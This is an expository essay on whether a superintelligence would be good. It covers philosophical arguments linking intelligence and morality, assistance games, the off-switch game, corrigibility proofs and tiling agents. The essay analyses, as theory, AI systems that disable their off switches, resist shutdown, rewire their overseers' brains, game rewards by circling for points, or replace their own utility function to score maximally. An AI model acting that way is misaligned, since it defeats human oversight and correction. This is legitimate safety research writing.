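A MIRI guide for newcomers describes a superintelligence whose goal is to maximise human happiness. The machine might find it easier to rewire our brains, so that we are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a world that suits us. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) sees "a glaring inconsistency" in a machine that is clever enough to be unstoppable and yet believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He finds it odd to call such a machine superintelligent, since we would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

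Loosemore quotes an earlier complaint by Bill Hibbard about a similar story, in which a machine trained to recognise human smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he treats working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence.

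We can set out the argument like this:

1. A superintelligence would understand what people mean by "happiness".
2. A machine that puts people in jars has misunderstood what they mean.
3. So a machine that puts people in jars is not a superintelligence.

The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from caring about it, so the second premise may be false. A tax adviser can know exactly what parliament wanted a law to achieve and still use a loophole in its wording. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, makes this point about a machine that drugs everyone to make them happy. The machine would know that its programmers didn't want this, and that they now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It wouldn't care, because they hadn't programmed it to want what they want.

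Someone could rescue the argument by refusing to call such a machine intelligent. The philosopher Antony Flew named this move "no true Scotsman". For example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When his friend mentions an uncle in Glasgow who does, the man replies that no *true* Scotsman does. The uncle refutes the original claim, so the man replaces it with one that no counterexample could refute, because anyone who takes sugar no longer counts as a true Scotsman.

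"No superintelligence would put us in jars" becomes true by definition if a machine that would put us in jars doesn't count as a superintelligence. As with the paperclip maximiser, withholding the name wouldn't make such a machine less dangerous. The definition also wouldn't show that a superintelligence is possible, just as the hospital director's definition doesn't show that there could be a perfect doctor.

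### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore has another argument that doesn't depend on the definition. In it, the programmers tell the machine that its plan for the jars comes from a design error. A machine that reasons well knows that it makes errors, because its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore thinks the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care", and so behaves as if its reasoning were infallible while knowing that it isn't. He doubts that any coherent system could tolerate this contradiction.

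Whether there is a contradiction depends on the machine's goal. If its goal is to make people happy, in whatever sense they use the word, their protests are evidence that it has misunderstood, and it should stop. If its goal is to raise the reading on a device that detects smiles, it can learn a lot about people from their protests but very little about the reading. It can be modest about all its beliefs and still have no reason to doubt that the jars will raise the reading.

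The same difference explains a dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky over a safeguard. They agree that part of the program could compare the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky warns that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approve of everything. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them *before* rewiring them. His question has force if checking is a rule that covers every action, including rewiring, but not if the programmers' satisfaction is just another quantity for the machine to maximise. Two equally intelligent machines could differ in this way, so their intelligence doesn't determine how they would treat us.

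Loosemore's own paper suggests that intelligence alone does not bring goodness, because he blames a particular kind of design, in which machines reason with explicit statements and maximise a utility function. He prefers systems in which a great many weak constraints jointly settle what to do, as he thinks they do in brains, and he cites about seven billion people as working examples. But some of those people have understood their victims' wishes perfectly well and harmed them anyway.

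Loosemore also predicts that a machine with the bad design would notice the contradiction and change itself. The 2014 paper says this would make the machine "safe". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, says only that the machine would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

Even if a superintelligence could understand "do what I mean", someone would have to make it care about what we mean. Programmers have to do this in an early version of the machine, which may not understand the instruction. They can't ask the finished machine for help, because it doesn't exist yet. That makes a beneficial superintelligence harder to build, but it is no reason to think one couldn't exist.

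### Better engines and better worlds

Other people make goodness part of intelligence less openly. They argue that an intelligent being must be able to tell better from worse, since it has to recognise a better proof or a better engine. A superintelligence, they say, would do this in every field, so it would recognise that forests and people are valuable and would give up any goal that destroyed them.

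This argument shifts between two senses of "better". Hexagons are better for saving wax because they divide a surface into cells of equal area with less wall than any other pattern. A superintelligence would surely discover this, and it could use the discovery to store honey or nerve gas. When we say that a living forest is better than a burnt one, we mean something else, and the geometry of honeycombs doesn't help us prove that.

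A defender might add that a machine which flattened the earth to build computers wouldn't be a real superintelligence, because a real one would have found a more elegant solution. This is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy again, since it protects the claim by redefining "superintelligence." Or the defender might replace "better" with something measurable, such as the complexity of a living system. That makes the claim clearer but less comforting, because a malaria parasite is also complex, and a machine devoted to complexity might protect it from us.

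### Moral truths that move whoever sees them

The substantive version doesn't include goodness in the meaning of "intelligence". It connects the two with three premises:

- **Moral realism:** there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so if torturing people for fun is wrong, it would still be wrong if everybody approved of it.
- **Discoverability:** we can know these truths, and a superintelligence would find them.
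- **Moral internalism:** anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it. On this view, there is something wrong with "I know I ought to help her, and I feel no inclination to".

If moral truths exist (realism), can be discovered (discoverability) and motivate anyone who accepts them (internalism), then a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung credits this argument to Häggström. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent internalism. The survey didn't ask about discoverability, but Dung says that few philosophers now deny it.

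Fewer philosophers accept all three premises than these figures might suggest. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. The percentages alone are consistent with any share from about 7 to 41 percent.

The premises also leave two gaps. First, a man can feel moved to visit his sick aunt and still stay at home, so a superintelligence's moral motive would have to be stronger than its other motives. Second, what is right would have to be good for people, and Conitzer's society of lizards gives reason to doubt that it is.

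### Would a superintelligence find them?

Those who think moral truths can be discovered often point to mathematics. A superintelligence would know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, though it could not see or touch either fact. If it can discover these truths by thinking, perhaps it can discover moral truths the same way.

But mathematicians have ways of catching mistakes that moral thinkers may lack. A false theorem contradicts something else they can prove, or an engineer relies on it and a bridge falls down. Someone can believe that only his own family's suffering matters without contradicting himself or making engineering mistakes. Two superintelligences that began with different moral assumptions might each make their beliefs perfectly consistent and still disagree. Someone could reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind can simply see which assumptions are true, but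 that is a further claim about minds, which moral realism doesn't imply.

Human history may provide some evidence. Dung's short summary of his paper, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, although much of the German population did. Perhaps the scientists' intelligence helped them see that Nazism was evil.

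The evidence that intelligence makes people good is weak. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and both were enthusiastic Nazis. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and the regime drove them out whatever they thought of it, so their departure does little to show that intelligent people rejected Nazism. Even if intelligence and decency were strongly linked in people, the link might come from something machines don't share, such as a childhood among people who cared for the child.

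### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung is willing to grant that intelligence brings moral understanding. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone and write the best papers on ethics, but he denies that it would therefore act on its answers.

His reason is like Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, that a machine would judge any new goal by its present one. For example, if you want your football team to win, changing that goal would be bad for your team, because you might then join its opponents.

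People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we can't reason away. This is partly right, since a hunger striker who refuses food for a cause still feels hungry. But she acts on the cause rather than the hunger, and what matters to us is how a superintelligence would act. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ, because training may fix a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning.

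The football example assumes that only an existing goal can motivate a machine. Strong internalists reject this because they think a sincere moral judgement brings a motive with it. Dung therefore replies to them separately, starting from the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice about right and wrong but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On their view, when she says "wrong", she means something like "what other people call wrong", or she doesn't fully grasp the concept.

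Strong internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement when it said so, which Dung says "is not comforting."

"Finding the moral truths" can therefore mean two things:

| What "finding the moral truths" means | Would any superintelligence do it? | Does it bring a motive? |
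|---|---|---|
| Giving correct answers to moral questions | Probably, if moral realism is true and the answers are discoverable | No, as the professor shows |
| Sincerely judging that an act is right or wrong | Only if it is already the kind of mind that such judgements move | Yes, if strong internalism is true |

The argument needs one meaning of "knowing" moral truths that makes both the discoverability premise and the internalism premise true. If knowing them only means having the right answers, the machine may know them all and not care. If knowing them includes caring about them, we can't assume that a superintelligence would find them unless we already know that it would care. A defender could reply that the professor lacks some knowledge, like a colour-blind person who can discuss red but has never seen it, and that a superintelligence would lack none. But if "superintelligence" means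 a mind that has this kind of knowledge, the argument is again true only by definition. If it means a mind that beats humans at science, strategy and so on, it might do so without this knowledge.

Once we set the definitions aside, the argument depends on the claim that whatever makes a machine intelligent enough to discover what is right also makes it care about doing it. Moral realism doesn't establish this claim, since there could be moral truths that fail to motivate some minds. Strong internalism doesn't establish it either, because it only affects how we describe those minds.

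Many internalists hold a weaker view, that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or meet some similar condition, and that other motives can override it. A superintelligence might not meet the condition. That is a problem for the argument that every superintelligence would be good, but not for the claim that a superintelligence can be beneficial, which requires only one that meets the condition. Even externalists, who think that moral judgement and motivation are separate, agree that many people have both.

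### Could a machine become intelligent without becoming good?

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical features of the world and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. As evidence, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it may be hard to remove a machine's sensitivity to right and wrong without damaging the rest of its intelligence. He claims only that machines might become moral by default, not that every superintelligence would be moral.

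Dung replies that being sensitive to right and wrong isn't the same as wanting to do right. But the football example is less convincing here. You protect your goal of winning because you already have it. A machine that is still learning may have no settled goal to protect. Railton's suggestion could be about how it acquires one.

Dung's better answer comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers can choose almost any reward, provided the system receives it often enough to learn from it. Some game-playing programs have become very good at something worthless, moving in circles forever, because this earned points even though it ignored the purpose of the game.

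These programs show that skill at a game doesn't require sensible goals, but a superintelligence would need a much wider range of skills. Dung accepts that we don't know whether a system could learn to solve a broad range of complicated real-world problems regardless of which reward it was trained on. Perhaps it would have to learn to cooperate with people, for instance, and would come to value cooperation. Or it might learn to cooperate only when doing so benefited it, as many people do. He also says that the final goal of a superintelligence would be harder to predict if engineers built it without reinforcement learning.

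### A machine that has to work out what it wants

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that even a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to ethics, because it would first have to find out what its goal was. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. The most important question is whether something still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If paperclips have to be useful, a machine that destroys everyone has failed at its own task. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn the answers.

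Petersen sees a dilemma in this. A machine that changes its final goal for a reason seems to have had a deeper goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors, while one that changes it for no reason hasn't learned anything. He avoids it by treating coherence as a standard that can guide the machine without being a goal itself. A person who wants to be happy, for example, decides what kind of life that involves by fitting together vague wishes and facts about the world. When Scrooge comes to value company more than money, we can't easily say whether he has changed his final goal or discovered what he wanted.

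Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would book an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a milder one on Wednesday. The philosopher Sharon Street has described how such a person would have to live. Her character Hortense books painful Tuesday surgery to save money on anaesthetic. Her plan conflicts with what she will want when Tuesday comes. She knows she will be horrified then and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital.

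Some people argue that the indifference of Parfit's man is irrational, as is a life devoted to paperclips, so a superintelligence would give up both. But "irrational" can mean either reasoning badly or caring about the wrong things. Bostrom answers that Parfit's man could be excellent at achieving his goals, and so very intelligent, even if he doesn't respond to some objective reasons. If we insist that a superintelligence must also care about the right things, we have gone back to the definitional version of the argument. Hortense's case does show that one strange preference would cause trouble for an intelligent planner, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't have that trouble, because its desire for paperclips doesn't change from day to day.

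Petersen argues that a machine that can copy itself has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, so it has to make its plans cohere with theirs. He extends this reasoning to the machine's human designers, whom he treats as its ancestors. A machine built to make paperclips should interpret that goal in light of its designers' goals, and they presumably wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals came in turn from other people, so the machine ends up looking for a coherent way to combine everybody's goals. Petersen thinks that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

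Petersen's step from descendants to ancestors seems the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to care what its descendants will want, because they will either carry on its work or undo it. What its ancestors wanted can't undo its work. A woman who inherits the family bakery has to consider whether her children will keep it open, but she can turn it into a bookshop without asking what her great-grandfather would have wanted. The step is more convincing if the machine's goal is still so vague that its makers' intentions are the best guide to it. Even then, something has to make the machine use that guide instead of interpreting the goal in whatever way is easiest.

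Coherence alone won't make an agent good. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also admits that his argument wouldn't apply to a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. If that goal were enough for a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

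Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. This is a personal estimate, but it illustrates how quickly a long argument loses strength, since six independent steps that are each 82 percent likely have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. To show that a beneficial superintelligence is possible, however, it would be enough if one machine could become ethical in the way Petersen describes.

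A machine that tried to follow it might also get stuck. Corabi (2017) argues in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* that a superintelligence could realistically be unable to act because the goals it might adopt conflict. For example, it might find equally good reasons to do whatever saves the most lives and never to kill an innocent person, and then have to choose between them. Petersen expects a superintelligence to be exceptionally good at resolving such conflicts. Corabi draws no firm conclusion, but if some conflicts have no resolution, greater intelligence wouldn't help the machine act.

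### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people assume that intelligence and goodness go together. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), using nine studies with 3,895 people in total. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans in advance.

In the four pilot studies, people who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral. One pilot illustrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which might have made the AI sound kind as well as clever, so the later studies used neutral descriptions.

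In the five main studies, British participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some compared a character before and after a sudden increase in intelligence, caused by a pill for Tom and by an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. From Study 2a onwards, Myers and Everett told participants to understand "intelligence" only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. The researchers also separated moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harm.

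| Study | People | Method | Effect of greater intelligence on perceived morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Each person read about one character with high or low intelligence, or high or low morality | Morality: ηp² = 0.12 |
| 1b | 739 | Each person rated one character before and after an increase in intelligence or morality | Morality: up about 1.1 points out of 7 for the AI and 0.2 for the man |
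| 2a | 353 | As in 1a, but only intelligence varied, under the narrow definition | Competence: ηp² = 0.50. Motivation: ηp² = 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | As in 1b, but only intelligence increased, under the narrow definition | Competence: up about 2.4 points. Motivation: d = 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the man |
| 3 | 365 | People said directly how much an increase in intelligence would change each trait | Competence: d = 1.25 for both. Motivation: d = 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for the man |

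Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that intelligence explains, after excluding variation explained by other factors in the study. Cohen's d is the size of a change divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. So people expected a more intelligent machine to understand morality much better, which is reasonable, and also to care about it a good deal more.

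In Myers and Everett's Study 3, people expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). In Study 2b, participants rated it slightly less dangerous than before (d = −0.17), though Myers and Everett call the evidence for this decrease weak.

These results don't show whether the participants were right. They may have been thinking of real AI systems, and Myers and Everett cite evidence that today's more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, which they attribute largely to companies' safety training. If so, people who judge a machine's morality by its intelligence will often be right as long as companies keep up that training. The descriptions of OmegaAI's intelligence didn't mention safety training.

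## Arguments from a design

A constructive argument for a beneficial superintelligence describes a machine and derives its good results from the description. An engineer can similarly show that a bridge can carry trains by drawing it and calculating the load, without having to argue that some suitable arrangement of steel must exist.

An argument from a design usually tries to prove that if a machine has a certain design and the world meets certain conditions, then some good result follows. Such a conditional theorem isn't circular if people can check its conditions without already knowing the result. For example, Pythagoras's theorem holds only for triangles with a right angle, and a builder can check the angle with a set square before measuring any sides. "If a machine always does what is best for people, then people will be better off" is also true, but it doesn't help, because nobody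 can check the condition without already knowing that the machine is beneficial.

### A machine that doesn't know what we want

Stuart Russell proposes to remedy the King Midas problem by no longer giving machines fixed goals. In his programme for "provably beneficial" AI, a machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence of them.

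Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues expressed this mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a human and a robot act in a shared world and always receive the same payoff, which depends on something that only the human knows. Researchers now call this an assistance game. In a kitchen, the unknown might be whether the cook wants soup or salad. If she takes out a saucepan, the robot can infer soup and start chopping onions. A robot that copied her would take out a second saucepan. The cook also gains when the robot understands her, so she may put the saucepan out early as a hint.

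### The off-switch game

The best-known result about such machines is about whether they would let us switch them off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Suppose a machine is considering whether to build a dam. The dam is worth either +10 or −8 to the people who live nearby, and the machine thinks these equally likely. It has three options:

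- **Build at once**, whatever anyone thinks. This is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1 on average.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the dam and wait.** A human who knows its true value will approve it if it is worth +10 and press the off switch if it is worth −8. This is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The machine waits because its goal is to do what is best for the people, and waiting is best for them. If the human switches it off, the machine has avoided a loss of 8.

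In general, let U be the value of the action. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), the average good result times the probability of a good result, and E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0), the same for bad results. For the dam, these are 5 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad results.

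The result depends on the machine treating the human's choice as information about whether the dam is a good idea. If lightning, rather than a human, might switch the machine off, waiting would be worth at most 1, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the dam is a bad idea.

Part of the benefit is already in the assumptions. The machine and the human have the same payoff, so the machine is on our side by design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state openly. A paperclip maximiser that was certain of its goal would have no such reason to defer to a human. But the theorem does not assume that the machine is willing to be switched off. Under the stated assumptions, that willingness follows from the machine's uncertainty together with the human's knowledge, which many people would not have guessed.

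### When the human makes mistakes

The theorem assumes that the human always makes the right choice. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong one with probability e, whatever the dam is worth. Waiting is then worth ½ × 10 × (1 − e) − ½ × 8 × e, or 5 − 9e. This is more than 1 only if e is below 4/9, so the machine waits for someone who is wrong 40 percent of the time but not half the time.

The machine tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident:

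| Machine's probability that the dam is good | Value of building at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | The machine waits if she errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The gain from waiting is:

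Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

- **σ²** is the variance of the machine's beliefs, which measures its uncertainty.
- **E[π′]** is how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value, on average.
- **μ** is the machine's average estimate of that value.
- **Pr(C)** is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess.

Uncertainty and a discerning human make waiting more attractive, while a strong opinion and a human who often overrules it make waiting less attractive.

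A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a button that stops the car, because the toddler doesn't know when to stop it and the car can already determine what it should do.

The theorem requires a human who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A superintelligence might regard all of us as unable to judge its plans, just as Conitzer's ants couldn't have judged the antifungal. If we approve plans by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5 in the example of the dam, so the machine builds at once. The theorem therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to defer to us only where our judgement adds something to its own. Where it adds nothing, the results depend on how well the machine has understood our preferences.

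The machine may have badly misunderstood our preferences. Suppose its list of possible preferences includes money, health and safety, but omits people's attachment to the valley that the dam would flood. By every item on the list, the dam is worth at least +5, though its true value is −8. The machine therefore treats any objection as a mistake. More evidence won't correct this, because updating by Bayes's rule can never raise a probability that started at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of this kind to future work. They also warn that a machine with other ways to learn about our preferences might disable its switch, learn about them that way, and then decide for itself.

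Making the machine doubt everything doesn't solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the original result as a fine balance, since an overconfident machine resists correction and a very uncertain one keeps asking and gets little done. In the original paper's simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when the machine had more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence presumably would.

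### From one decision to a real assistant

The dam example, with two possible values, is a very small problem. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments with assistance games mostly had around ten or fewer possible settings for the human's preferences, with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own assistant works in an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. That makes the approach more plausible as engineering, though the number alone doesn't show that those goals include what people care about.

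Two papers from July 2026 show how much theorists can now prove about assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves these games exactly, but only when the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. The general problem is still too hard to solve while the robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives an efficient method for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised programs can quickly solve many problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

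A guarantee of 63 percent does not meet the standard of the best attainable outcome, but it could easily leave people better off than they would be without an assistant. Neither result is specifically about superintelligence, and both assume that the assistant shares the human's objective.

Assistance games also become harder when the assistant serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and that people may have reasons to mislead the machine. Suppose the machine tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. If Ann slightly prefers a clinic and Bob badly wants a bridge, Ann does better by acting as though she cared only about a clinic. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which people show their preferences by making choices they have to live with. Anyone who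 pretends is then stuck with a worse choice, which reduces the temptation.

### Obedience by design

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it thinks we know something. A designer who finds that too fragile could make deference part of the goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper uses five conditions from earlier work by Soares and others:

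- The system shuts down when asked.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
- Any further agents it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Nayebi gives the machine separate scores for deference, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task, and weights them so that the safety scores dominate. Suppose deference has a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1, and the machine scores +1 on deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once. Waiting then earns 200 more points than acting at once. If the task score ranges from −10 to 10, it can change the total by at most 20. Further conditions on the weights stop the other scores from making up the difference. In a single round, every optimal policy therefore leaves the switch working, tells the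 truth, and waits for approval, even the toddler's.

The conclusion here is almost an assumption, since a machine that earns most of its points by waiting will wait. The theorem also shows that no other score can override this, and that small errors in learning the scores make misbehaviour only slightly more likely. These results are useful to an engineer, but they don't show that obedience is good for anyone.

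Nayebi proves that it needn't be. Suppose a dam is worth +8 or −10 with equal chance, and the human approves everything. An obedient machine then does harm, with an average result of −1. If the values are +10 and −8, a machine that builds without asking does good on average, though it isn't corrigible. To derive benefit from obedience, Nayebi has to add two assumptions:

- **Vigilance:** the human stops the machine whenever, given what she knows, she should expect its action to be worse than switching it off.
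- **Caution:** switching it off has an average value of at least zero.

If a person reliably stops every plan that looks harmful, and stopping is harmless, it isn't surprising that the average result is at least zero. Most of the benefit comes from the assumption that the person is reliable. "At least zero" is also a low standard, because a machine that is always off meets it.

The guarantee for a single round can hold even if the machine sometimes misbehaves. If safe behaviour brings an average gain of 5 and misbehaviour a loss of at most 10, the expected result is at least zero as long as the machine misbehaves no more than a third of the time, because ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10 = 0.

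The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is much weaker. It requires g ≥ B, where B is the greatest value that any round can have and g is the lowest expected value of a safe round. Since g can't exceed B, the two must be equal, and the formula then allows no error. Nayebi at one point describes g as a total over time, which would make the requirement easier to satisfy, but the formal definition is about single rounds. The problem arises because the guarantee allows for a switched-off machine being worth as much as B. If being off is always worth zero, as in the off-switch game, reasoning similar to that for the single round should give a more useful guarantee.

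Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some given program stops running. A program that could predict every such agent could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The result matters when an attacker may have rewritten the agent arbitrarily, but it doesn't prevent designers from choosing an agent that they can verify.

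### Dearnaley's ten steps

Assistance games leave the machine to work out our preferences as it goes along. Roger Dearnaley, replying to Roko's lookup-table proof, sketched a more explicit procedure:

1. Build a superintelligence that can model people and the world very accurately over long periods and can estimate its own uncertainty.
2. Use it to predict how desirable a representative sample of people would call some state of the world, X.
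3. Give less weight to people who are drunk, ill, addicted or fanatical.
4. Adjust for how their opinions would change if they learned more, thought for longer or lived in X.
5. Average the opinions by some fair method.
6. Add up the result over everyone alive in X, and over time.
7. Estimate how wrong all this could be, and mark X down accordingly.
8. Find the state with the highest score among all those that could be brought about.
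9. Find the most reliable plan for reaching it, keeping options open and continuing to learn on the way.
10. "Profit".

The last step is a joke about a cartoon business plan with a piece missing, so Dearnaley evidently expected readers to look for the gap.

Roko objected mainly to step 8, because an unrestricted search for the highest score is dangerous. If you score childminders by quality divided by cost, choosing the top scorer from twenty local candidates is probably fine, but choosing it from every possible arrangement of matter in a cube two metres across is not, because something terrible may happen to score highest. Roko would start with human candidates and then use interviews and drug tests.

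Dearnaley answered that step 7 deals with this. When we choose the best-looking of many options, we tend to choose one that we have overestimated. Suppose forty hospital plans would each save 100 lives, and our estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan will probably seem to save about 120. With 200,000 plans, it will seem to save about 144. Dearnaley would therefore subtract several standard deviations from each estimate before comparing them, and subtract more when there are more options. If we subtract two, a familiar plan with an estimate of 100 lives and a standard deviation of 1 falls to 98. A strange plan with an estimate of 110 and a standard deviation of 10 falls to 90, so we would choose the familiar one.

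This is an answer to Roko, but applying it to the cube requires extraordinary caution. Choosing among twenty childminders takes a little over 4 bits of information. Dearnaley put the figure for the cube at a large multiple of Avogadro's number, which is about 6 × 10^23. Even with 10^24 bits, the largest overestimate would be about a trillion standard deviations if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve. The machine would have to reject nearly everything it wasn't almost perfectly sure of. Dearnaley points out that real errors often have shared causes, which reduces the necessary correction, but that large errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts. Roko remained sceptical that this would work in practice, because the universe is messy.

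Step 6 also contains a moral judgement that many people would dispute. If ten billion people rate their world at 6 and thirty billion rate theirs at 3, the totals are 60 billion and 90 billion, so the machine ranks the larger, less happy population higher.

The possibility claim depends most on the first step, "Build a superintelligence," which gives no reason to think that anyone could. The sketch therefore can't persuade somebody who doubts that superintelligence is possible. It isn't circular about benefit, however, because step 1 describes abilities to predict and doesn't mention good results. Somebody who doubts that a superintelligence can be beneficial could accept step 1 and still object to the later steps.

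The sketch depends most on an assumption in the words "use it": that the superintelligence will answer the questions in steps 2 to 7 honestly and then carry out the plan in step 9, although it might have a plan of its own. This is plausible if it only makes predictions and has no goals. If it has goals, somebody must already have made them agree with the procedure, which is most of what people mean by alignment. The sketch is best read as a detailed description of a goal. It shows that "what people would want on reflection" can be spelled out further than critics sometimes suggest, but it doesn't demonstrate that the thing described is possible, as Leibniz required of a real definition.

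### Successors that a machine can trust

Any of these machines might change once it starts to improve itself. Some substantive conceptions of superintelligence, such as Good's, include that ability. A machine that is kind to people might benefit them only briefly if its successors are not.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, repeating like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent trusts a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

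Suppose machine A acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. Suppose also that A could build a faster machine B that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can infer that B will take an action only if T proves it safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how A can use that seemingly harmless principle. For any sentence P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P. A can therefore apply the principle only to actions that it could prove safe by itself, but B is meant to find plans that A would never have thought of. If T could prove the principle for every sentence, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1.

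A could use stronger axioms than B does, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But B would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

The obstacle limits what a machine can prove about its successors, but it doesn't show that goals will drift. It would apply to a paperclip maximiser as much as to a kind machine. Some parents are right to leave the family farm to their children without proof that the children will run it well.

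### Which machines keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set aside logical proof and ask which machines would choose to change their own goals. In one example, a machine that is meant to care about winning plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

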